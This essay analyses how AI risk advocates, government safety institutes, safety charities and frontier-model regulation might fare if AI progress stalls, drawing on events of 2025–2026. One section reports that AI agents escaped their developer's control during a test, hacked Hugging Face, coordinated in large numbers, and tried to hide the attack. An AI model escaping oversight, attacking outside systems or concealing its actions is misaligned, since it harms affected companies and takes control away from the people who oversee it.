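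The advocates had made this mistake easier. Two weeks after GPT-5 came out, The Atlantic published *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), which called them "harder to dismiss". In it Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter asking for a pause, said, "We're two years away from something we could lose control over", according to a repost of the article. Soares said it was already too late to develop adequate safeguards. A White House adviser who read only the most quotable advocates could in good faith have concluded that all of the advocates expected catastrophe by 2027.

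Krishnan would still have been wrong to treat a delay as a refutation. Zvi conceded that if "imminent" meant within six months, or perhaps a year, Krishnan had a reasonable point. But policymakers usually have to plan further ahead than that, and nothing about GPT-5 ruled out AGI within five years. Zvi compared Krishnan to someone who hears in 1906 that a war between the great powers is becoming more likely, and says in 1911 that the danger was imaginary. The comparison is a little too convenient, because we know that war broke out in 1914. Someone who warned in 1975 of a nuclear war between the superpowers could also have said in 1980 and 1985 that a delay was not a refutation, and that war has still not happened.

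### How the advocates replied

For a December 2025 series on AI hype, a contributor to *MIT Technology Review* asked 20 AI risk advocates whether recent events had changed their views, and the magazine published interviews with some of them. The contributor's introduction, which Obsolete reprints, describes the advocates as undeterred. They regarded talk of a bubble as a minor obstacle and GPT-5 as more distracting than informative.

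Most of them did now expect dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. Some were relieved. "Thank God we have more time," said Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher. They were also frustrated, because officials were citing the delay as a reason to do less. Kokotajlo thought AI policy was getting worse and called the two advisers' posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has written a book on controlling AI, said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". This is true of his own argument that a machine more capable than people will be dangerous if it pursues the wrong goals, whenever somebody builds it. It is less true of the movement's publicity. Tegmark's two-year timeline and the title of *AI 2027* got attention because they were about imminence, and advocates who benefit from that attention can't credibly disown the dates when they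 become awkward.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a better reply. She pointed out that experts had once thought AGI was many decades away, and that most now thought it was between a few years and 20 years away. If a typical estimate had fallen from 40 years to 10, and the disappointments of 2025 then raised it to 12, it would still be 28 years shorter than it had been. Toner said that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, a lot of people should be working on it, a conclusion that doesn't depend on how good GPT-5 was.

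One forecast from the industry had clearly failed by then. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Zvi, who had bet against it at the time, estimated in September that the true figure was about 40% of all code, and 20% to 25% of the code that people actually used. (One of his readers replied that Amodei might have meant only the code at Anthropic, but if so, he should have specified that.) The prediction was about a product, but Amodei also makes predictions about catastrophe, and listeners may well judge those warnings by it.

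### The moving dates of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. When they began writing, he thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but by publication his median estimate had moved to 2028. In November he wrote on X that it was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. At the end of December, the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model that put the full automation of computer programming about three years later than its earlier model had. A year after moving his estimate to 2030, Kokotajlo said that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all".

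*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post addressed to members of effective altruism, the charitable movement to which many risk advocates belong, complains that forecasters keep "kicking the can down the road". It notes that the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a prediction website, moved from 2030 to 2033 within a year. The post accepts that a moderate adjustment can be reasonable, but compares repeated ones to Elon Musk's habit of postponing his own predictions. It recommends that forecasters whose dates keep slipping question their basic assumptions.

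A forecast date for AGI can slip without the forecaster having made a mistake. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI every year. There is then an even chance that it will come within about six and a half years, which makes that their median date. If AGI hasn't come after a year, the median is still six and a half years away, so the date is now a year later even though their estimate of the yearly chance hasn't changed. But the Metaculus forecast slipped by three years in one year, which is more than this effect can explain. Those forecasters had learned something that made them less confident in fast progress.

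A forecaster who uses evidence properly should be surprised in both directions, and someone who only ever moves the date back is probably too optimistic about speed (or too pessimistic about survival). Kokotajlo moved his date back twice and then brought it forward by about three years, which doesn't fit the pattern that the critics described. The changes also show that no single date of his deserves much weight. A legislator who followed Kokotajlo, the best-known forecaster in the field, would have written a bill in April 2025 to be ready for 2027, relaxed that November, and panicked the next November.

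None of this reached the public very clearly. The scenario is still called *AI 2027*, and few readers of a story follow its author's later posts. If progress stalls next year, people will remember the title. Advocates can point out that the author had doubted the date for most of the time since publication, but critics can answer that he had returned to that date just before it proved wrong.

### The charge that warnings helped the companies

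Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, says the advocates strengthened the companies they were trying to restrain. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that by saying these models would soon change the world, advocates gave the models' makers free publicity and helped convince the White House that the nation's survival depended on them.

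Marcus connects this to a dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or for drones that operate without human control. Hegseth turned on the company, and OpenAI signed a contract instead. Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part" because of the hype, and worries that governments will now rely on unreliable systems in war.

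Marcus's causal claim is weak. The companies spent far more on promoting AI than the advocates spent on warning about it, and a defense secretary could easily want a useful technology without reading about extinction. Marcus doesn't show that anyone in the Pentagon cared what the doomers thought. But he has noticed a real difficulty. Saying that AI will decide the future of the world gives people a reason to be careful, but it also gives anyone who already fears China a reason to build it first. If Marcus is right, the warnings did harm because people believed them, so an advocate could be proved right about the danger and still be to blame for that harm.

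A stall would make the accusation more damaging. Investors who had lost money in a market correction could say that the advocates had helped inflate the price of AI companies, and the advocates couldn't reply that at least they had been right. Marcus might do rather well. He wants society to work much harder on AI safety and thinks 10 to 20 years isn't long to prepare, but in 2025 he drafted an essay saying that forecasts of two or three years didn't pass "the sniff test". As support, he listed things the models got wrong, including counting letters and following the rules of chess. Some of that list is now out of date, but after several years without progress, a safety advocate who had always doubted the short timelines would be useful to the cause. He also warned that other advocates might create a boy-who-cried-wolf problem for when real AGI arrives.

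### Whether the public stopped worrying

There is little sign that the public became less worried about AI in late 2025, though the polling is inconclusive. The Pew Research Center found that about half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025, up from 37% in 2021. Pew conducted the 2025 survey in June, two months before GPT-5's release, so it can't show whether disappointment with the model changed people's views.

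*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September, when talk of a stall was at its loudest, and became a bestseller (Singal, *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*). In December, Christian leaders from several denominations were calling for caution over AI, according to a report that Goldman (2025) summarized. Their worries included AI's effect on families, a concern that would not have depended much on how good GPT-5 was.

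Commentators were more easily swayed. In *The AI vibe shift*, the essayist Rohit Krishnan described a change of mood "from doom to realism", in which people who had once feared that even a slightly better AI might set off an explosion were now talking about the everyday problems businesses had in using it. By the end of the year some writers were pushing back. An essay in The Argument, an online magazine, reviewed predictions for 2025 and found that people who based their forecasts on how much they liked or hated AI had done badly.

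Legislators didn't obviously lose interest either. California's governor signed the first major American AI safety law less than eight weeks after GPT-5 came out, and some members of Congress had begun to ask about AGI. The federal government was hostile to such rules, but it had been hostile before GPT-5, which gave it an argument for its existing policy. Trump had removed regulatory barriers to AI development by executive order in January 2025, and he issued an order against state AI laws that December after Congress had refused to restrict them, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts.

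Sacks's own statements fit this reading, as his conclusion stayed the same from August 2025 to August 2026 even though the evidence changed a great deal. In August 2025 he said events had shown the doomers to be wrong. By November, according to Roytburg (2025) in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, he was blaming the public's dislike of AI on a billion-dollar campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", so he apparently thought the doomers were winning people over. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026). In August 2026, after the worst AI incidents so far, he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licenses. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

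### What brought the alarm back

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, which worried people who had never thought much about superintelligence. In late July, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI hadn't noticed until Hugging Face told it, according to Singal. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed similar incidents.

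A report by independent researchers in August made the first incident look worse. About 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack, tried to hide it, and left tens of thousands of messages on boards they had built for themselves, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Although the agents weren't superhumanly clever, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the report, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and doubted there would be another warning as clear.

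For years the advocates had described AI systems that slip out of control while pursuing a goal nobody meant to give them. Critics had called this science fiction, but now there was a 91-page report about it. Leicht had written after GPT-5 that safety policy lacked a political home, partly because people on the American left disagreed that AI was about to transform the world. A year later The Nation, one of the left's oldest magazines, was telling readers to be afraid and calling for aggressive regulation.

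In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* this was "not unreasonable".

If progress stalls now, people may forget that Coxon said "could" and that Hubinger gave a probability. In January 2031 they can easily check whether humanity has survived.

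Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the speed of development, and for governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators. Altman, who had apologized for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier, agreed that progress might be too fast and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

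### People who were not persuaded

Many people still distrusted the alarm, and most of them questioned who was raising it and what that person stood to gain, rather than accusing the advocates of having cried wolf.

In *AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』、そしてアポカロプティミストとして生きること*, the Japanese writer yomoyomo (2026) found it odd that Amodei was now asking for AI to slow down after telling a documentary filmmaker that it was a train that would run over anyone in front of it. He suspected that Amodei knew nobody could stop the race, or that he hoped regulation would keep newcomers out. Agreement among the heads of the big American companies looked to him a little like a cartel. He also quotes Masayuki Hatta, who pointed out that Anthropic was planning to raise up to $100 billion from investors with a prospectus that warned of risks to human existence. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits,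 so Hatta didn't think the warning proved that Anthropic was serious about safety. As of early October, he could find no concrete step that Anthropic had taken since Amodei's appeal. Anthropic later took one by briefly delaying the training of its next models.

The journalist Jeff Jarvis, also quoted by yomoyomo, thinks reporters repeat the executives' predictions of doom without checking them and so distract the public from the harm AI is already doing. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies that harm, compares talk of runaway models to asking whether a collapsed bridge decided to fall. She says people would ask who built such a flimsy bridge and whether an inspector approved it.

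If AI progress stalled, Gebru's objection would hold up better than the advocates' warnings, because a poorly built AI system, like a flimsy bridge, is dangerous even if nobody ever builds a bigger one. She disagrees with the advocates about what happened at Hugging Face, but her questions about permits and inspections lead to much the same rules on testing as their warnings do. A legislator who had stopped believing in superintelligence could therefore still use her questions.

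Prospect's essay pointed out that Coxon and Hubinger had said nothing new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out the argument in a 2014 book, and Stephen Hawking had repeated it for years. The essay attributed the strong reaction to a culture that assumes technologists must know best, and quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who complained that journalists treat industry insiders as experts and label everyone else "sceptics". This is a fair criticism of the coverage, but the incidents of that summer are surely also a large part of why such an old claim made such an impact in 2026.

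Some critics did cite failed predictions, but mostly about subjects other than AI. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), published before the summer's incidents, placed AI last in a series of predicted technological disasters that never came, after nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming. It accepted that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* was less careful. It called AI doomerism a copy of climate alarm, whose dates "passed, but the demands did not recede". Those dates were for drowned cities and an ice-free Arctic, and the article tied them to AI by naming people who had warned about both climate change and AI, such as the environmentalist Bill McKibben. This suggests that AI risk advocates can be blamed for another cause's failed predictions before any of their own have failed.

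Skeptics can also be judged on their past predictions. In a public quarrel with the psychologist Steven Pinker that autumn, Alexander claimed in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that at every stage since GPT-2 in 2019, Pinker had found it implausible that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. Pinker argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep increasing, and that any system is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. Alexander is hardly a neutral judge, and a skeptic who was wrong about GPT-3 could still be right about superintelligence. Still, the people who said in 2025 that AI had hit a wall have faced few visible consequences. Krishnan said the idea of imminent AGI had been proven wrong, and a little over a year later OpenAI decided against releasing its newest model because of safety concerns.

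### How far 2025 resembled a stall

The doubts of 2025 lasted less than a year. No advocate's predicted date for catastrophe passed in that time, so none had to explain a failed prediction, and anyone who doubted that AI was still improving could try a better model within months. If scaling stalled, advocates would immediately have no better models to point to, and a year or two later the predicted dates would start to pass without a catastrophe.

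The attack in 2025 also came from people who had opposed the advocates all along. That may be why it did so little measurable damage, since critics like Sacks had never trusted the advocates. After a real stall, former supporters would be more dangerous critics, such as a senator who had sponsored a bill or a donor who had funded ten years of research. As far as anyone can tell, few such supporters turned against the advocates because of GPT-5. The policymakers whom Leicht heard asking about the supposed flop seem to have been undecided.

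The heads of AI companies changed their tone only after agents had broken into real computers. Zvi's rebuttal about GPT-5 was largely right, and the trend lines supported it, but the advocates didn't recover by winning that argument. If progress stalled tomorrow, the agents of 2026 would still exist and could break into computers again. Alarm about hacking could therefore last through a stall, and advocates who talked about it would probably find an audience. They would have more trouble convincing people that much more powerful systems were coming.

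Leicht feared that falling share prices would discredit the advocates, and the market correction of October and November has so far partly tested this. In November, Mother Jones still reported that people in AI safety were more frightened than before. A crash may take longer than two months to change what officials believe, or it may not be enough on its own while newspapers are still full of things AI has just done.

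## How safety institutes and safety charities could lose their funding

The market correction of late 2026 could reduce donations to AI safety research even if nobody changes their mind about the danger, because some of the donors own technology shares. Ministers and legislators fund the government institutes, and they have other reasons to cut that funding. A stall could reduce both sources of money, though probably at different times.

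### What keeps an institute open

A safety institute is easiest to close if it exists only by a minister's decision. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, and its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), both lack their own law setting out their duties. The European Union's AI Office is more secure because it enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, and the European Parliament and national governments would have to change the law to take that work away. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many of them promote AI rather than check its safety.

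A law establishing a safety institute wouldn't guarantee its funding, because legislators can stop funding an agency without abolishing it. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by statute to advise it on science. Republicans won both houses in 1994 and ended the office's funding the next year. The office closed, although Congress never repealed the statute. Some of its reports had annoyed Republicans, but it hadn't predicted a catastrophe that didn't happen.

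British departments get budgets for several years at a time, so the institute might keep its funding through the first year or two of a stall, unless ministers moved the money elsewhere in the department. But the American center needs new money from Congress every year.

Both institutes rely on AI companies to volunteer their models for testing. During a stall there would be fewer new models to test, and a company short of cash might no longer spare engineers to help the testers. But it might also want a government test to reassure nervous customers.

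An institute is most likely to keep its funding by doing work that people would want even if AI never improved again, such as writing technical standards or checking whether criminals can use today's models for fraud and hacking. Research on controlling far more capable systems, which many risk advocates care about most, doesn't qualify.

But useful work may continue even if the institute that does it closes. Britain's 2026 budget also gave £70 million to a center for finding weaknesses in the nation's networks and £40 million to a new unit to investigate AI agents that go wrong, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). If progress stopped, a finance minister looking for savings could ask why a separate institute was also testing models' hacking abilities.

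### Britain's institute

Britain founded the world's first publicly backed AI safety institute in November 2023, according to Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. A Conservative government set it up, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on national security and crime, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). The government said the institute's work "won't change", according to Jennings-Trace's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, but it also added a team to study criminal misuse.

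Two press comparisons imply that the British institute's budget is between $80 million and $90 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the American center's $10 million budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the American center had about $15 million, including a loan, and that the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

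Britain's AI Security Institute says it has over 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A prime minister considering closing the institute would presumably hear from an adviser who works there, which may protect it as much as a statute would.

In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million. Spread over three years, that would raise its yearly budget by about 60%. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the money to that year's incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Nvidia's shares had been falling for more than two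 weeks by then, so the start of a market correction did not stop the Treasury from promising the money.

Ministers said the package was needed to protect infrastructure, public services and businesses from "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented it alongside help for British AI firms. Much of the case for protection would still hold if AI stopped improving, so the funding might well continue. The institute's research on more powerful future systems would be harder to defend, and safety research is cut back in "Slow Burn".

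### The American center

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 under an executive order that Trump revoked in his first week back in office, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The center was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This focus seemed to exclude the risk of AI systems escaping human control, which nobody had yet demonstrated outside an experiment.

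The center changed its name again after Trump ordered the executive branch on September 29, 2026, to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the US Department of Commerce explained. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same duties that Lutnick announced in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The center's funding barely changed during all this. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That was about half a percent of NIST's total of $1.85 billion, as reported in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Transformer's figure of $15 million is higher because it includes a year's share of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Flat funding amounts to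 a gradual cut for an agency that competes with AI companies for staff, but it began under Biden.

The Trump administration had removed the word "safety" from the center's name, but it then asked to more than double the center's budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows the center going from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in the request for fiscal 2027, while NIST as a whole would lose 28%, excluding projects that members of Congress had added for their own districts and states. The administration planned to spend the center's money on testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, studying Chinese models, and assessing how fast AI was progressing.

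Meanwhile the center lost much of its independence. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because it disliked his former employer, Anthropic, according to Transformer. In June it stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. NIST's page does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in the middle of that month, so the administration may have objected less to assessments of foreign models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety that summer, was on OpenAI's board by November.

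In October the White House was planning to bring in three of the center's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News later reported that officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics feared that the administration would alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more money.

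Transformer concluded in the summer that the center was being sidelined but wasn't under threat. The center had played only a minor part when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, a decision that Transformer attributes to a struggle among presidential advisers. Most of the damage to the center didn't show up in its budget, so the budget alone would be a poor indicator of a backlash. In any case, the damage came in a year when alarm about AI was rising.

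Members of both parties want to establish the center in law. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsors the House bill, thinks it is unhealthy for every new administration to start a new agency (MeriTalk, *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). Four senators introduced a similar bill in February 2026 (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*), and the House science committee approved Obernolte's bill in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

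Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center. He thinks it needs about $100 million, but a House rule kept the committee from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, Transformer reports. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September, though Obernolte hoped for a vote in December. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to appropriate the money each year.

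### The Paris summit and the reasons for the change

Governments had begun to turn away from catastrophic risk before they renamed either institute. Their 2023 and 2024 AI summits had focused on safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, which called for AI to be safe and trustworthy. Startups Magazine reported that they cited concerns about national security and global governance. The British government also complained that the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*. A government could object to vagueness and still care about safety, so Britain's refusal is weaker evidence of declining concern about safety than Vance's speech is.

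Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, a July 2025 commentary, welcomed the shift. It argued that AI companies were not close to building anything that could threaten humanity, that larger training runs were bringing diminishing returns, and that researchers with limited resources should work on more urgent harms. It cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

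The commentary is a clear case of using a perceived stall to argue for spending less on catastrophic risk. But it came five months after the summit, so it can't have caused the change. It also aged badly, because it found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician, and 15 months later OpenAI's agents were finishing many short research assignments without help. It accepted that developers would have to solve the problem of controlling AI before they built generally intelligent systems, so it argued for postponing that work rather than abandoning it.

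The governments mostly gave the opposite reason, that they expected a great deal from AI and did not want safety rules to get in the way. Lutnick's announcement promised "transformational advances" and described the systems as developing rapidly. No well-known dated prediction of catastrophe had failed by then, and tests showed AI improving. The United States had a new president, and Britain's government, seven months into office, had decided to put economic growth first.

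### Telling politics from lost credibility

The events of 2025 showed that an election or a new set of priorities can lead a government to cut its safety institute even while AI is advancing. If a future government makes such a cut during a stall, the advocates' failed warnings may not be the cause.

The timing of a funding cut would help show whether the stall caused it. A cut that a party had promised before the stall began can't be due to the stall, but one made soon after a well-known forecast's deadline had passed is more likely to be. Internal documents would be better evidence than speeches, since a minister who wanted the money for something else could use a failed prediction as an excuse. A legislator who had sponsored an institute's funding and then turned against it, without changing party or office, would be stronger evidence still.

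Comparing countries could also separate the causes, because a stall would reach all of them at about the same time, while elections happen at different times. Suppose that two years into a stall, institutes had lost an average of 50% of their budgets in countries with new governments and 30% in countries with the same government. If other science agencies in both groups had lost 10%, general austerity could explain 10 points of the 50% loss, and the change of government perhaps another 20. The remaining 20 points would be due to something about AI. But with only a dozen or so institutes in the world, one unusual country could badly distort the averages.

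Even those 20 points might not reflect a loss of trust. An institute that tests new models has less to do when there are few of them, so a minister who believed every warning might still cut its budget. Whether the minister keeps the small team that watches for signs of renewed progress is a better test of trust. A minister who trusted the advocates would probably keep that team while cutting the rest, because it would cost little and be more useful in a stall than at any other time. One who thought the advocates had been wrong all along would have no reason to keep it.

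Advocates' credibility can also fall without a funding cut. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. More than two dozen House members from both parties have already joined a new caucus on AI safety. If a stall began in 2027, the new majority might raise the center's budget anyway, which would conceal any damage to the advocates' reputation for a year or two.

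### Donors who own technology shares

Many safety charities depend on a few rich people rather than on ministers. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of work on AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation still appeared to hold shares in Facebook's parent company, Meta, in 2024. Coefficient Giving is also the primary funder of the publication Transformer, which discloses this, so a bad year for one donor could affect both safety research and some of the reporting on it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds many smaller safety groups, led an early investment in Anthropic.

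Anthropic may become a larger source of money than either. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all its co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Most of that wealth is in shares they can't easily sell until the company goes public. A market correction that delayed those sales would delay the donations too, even if Anthropic were doing well.

Falling markets have reduced charitable spending before. In 2022, when Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value, Open Philanthropy cut its planned grants to global health charities for that year from $500 million to $350 million. That November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its charitable fund had promised more than $100 million in grants, including some for AI safety, and could not pay many of them.

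One risk advocate warned in 2024 that a crash in AI shares could cause similar losses, though probably on a smaller scale. Options prices at the time implied about a 15% chance that Nvidia would lose more than half its value within a year. In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia lost almost half its value in about six weeks. Foundations usually plan their grants well ahead, so any effect on charities would probably show up in 2027.

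A fund with $10 billion that spends 5% a year gives away $500 million. If its assets halve and it keeps to 5%, it gives $250 million less a year, which is 25 times what Congress gives the American center annually. A more diversified fund, with 40% of its $10 billion in AI shares, would have $6.8 billion left if those shares halved and its other assets fell by 20%. It would then give $160 million less a year.

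Some donors deliberately hold AI shares so that they will have more money to reduce the danger from AI if it advances quickly. If AI stalls, they will have less money but need it less urgently. This strategy, called mission hedging, makes sense as long as share prices follow the technology. In the autumn of 2026, share prices fell for other reasons while AI kept improving, so a donor using the strategy would have had less money to address a growing danger.

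Critics of the strategy say it gives safety donors a financial interest in the companies they are supposed to restrain, and some want them to sell. Selling would remove that conflict of interest but would not fully protect the grants, because other investments tend to fall when AI shares do. Selling could also be expensive. If AI companies grew from 5% of the stock market to 50%, a donor who had held only AI shares would end up with about ten times as much as one who had held the whole market.

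A stall would be worse for charities than a market correction alone, because donors could lose both money and confidence in the advocates. Suppose the $10 billion fund had been giving 20% of its grants to AI safety, and that donors who doubted the warnings would cut this share to 10%.

| What happens | Total grants | Share for AI safety | Grants for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $500 million | 20% | $100 million |
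| Assets halve | $250 million | 20% | $50 million |
| Donors lose confidence | $500 million | 10% | $50 million |
| Both | $250 million | 10% | $25 million |

Either of the two middle rows could cut safety grants by half, so that drop alone wouldn't show which one had happened. If both happened, charities would lose three-quarters of this money while newspapers were calling them alarmists and officials had stopped returning their calls. The advocate who gave the 2024 warning expected these troubles to worsen one another, with canceled projects hurting morale, low morale causing quarrels, and quarrels attracting more bad press. The field would also lose the training of researchers who left.

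The fund could avoid the cut if its donors were willing to use up their savings. If it had $5 billion left and earned 5% a year, it could keep giving $500 million annually for about 14 years. Donors who still believed the warnings might see a stall as a good time to do this, since it would give researchers longer to prepare, but those who had come to see the warnings as a false alarm would have little reason to.

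## How rules on frontier models could be weakened or removed

Frontier-model rules might outlast the charities that campaigned for them, because a law doesn't need a yearly grant to stay in force. But a rule can lose its effect in several ways besides repeal. Since 2025, governments have repealed, postponed and tried to override AI rules. These cases show how a rollback works, though they all happened while AI was advancing quickly rather than after a stall.

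### Repeal and postponement

An executive order is the easiest kind of rule to remove, because a new president can revoke it without Congress. President Biden's order of October 2023, which led to the US AI Safety Institute, also required companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The Republican Party promised to repeal the order in its platform of July 2024, which said the order hindered innovation. Trump then revoked it, and Congress has not replaced the reporting requirement. As with the safety institutes, the change of government is enough to explain the repeal.

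A legislature must vote to repeal a statute. Colorado passed a law in 2024 to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to give people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

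The European Union postponed some of its rules instead. Under its AI Act of 2024, duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, were due to start in August 2026. A regulation known as the digital omnibus, in force since July 27, moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives two official reasons for the delay, neither of which depends on how fast AI is improving: technical standards were late, and countries had been slow to set up national authorities.

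A delay can permanently exempt some systems. If a company sells a high-risk system before the duties start, the duties will generally apply to that system only if the company later changes its design significantly. Companies now have at least another year to sell systems on those terms, and during a stall they might have little reason to redesign them.

The same regulation added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) gives December 2 as the start date. The omnibus did not postpone the separate duties on general-purpose models, a broad category that includes the most capable models.

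In 2026, legislators weakened Colorado's AI law and the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, which both addressed present harms, while rules about catastrophe went ahead. The likely reason is that the weakened rules would have burdened thousands of employers, banks and hospitals, while frontier-model rules burden perhaps a dozen developers, so fewer businesses ask for relief from them. Rules about present harms may therefore not be the safest from being weakened in a stall, even though they don't depend on AI getting better.

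### Federal override of state law

Congress could override many state rules with a single law, but it has so far refused to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Trump's December 2025 order told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge these laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law. The Justice Department has since folded its AI task force into a new one with broader aims,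 including prosecuting fraud and foreign misuse, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Political pressure has worked better than legal theory against rules on frontier models. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a frontier-model bill there was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to bring the bill back.

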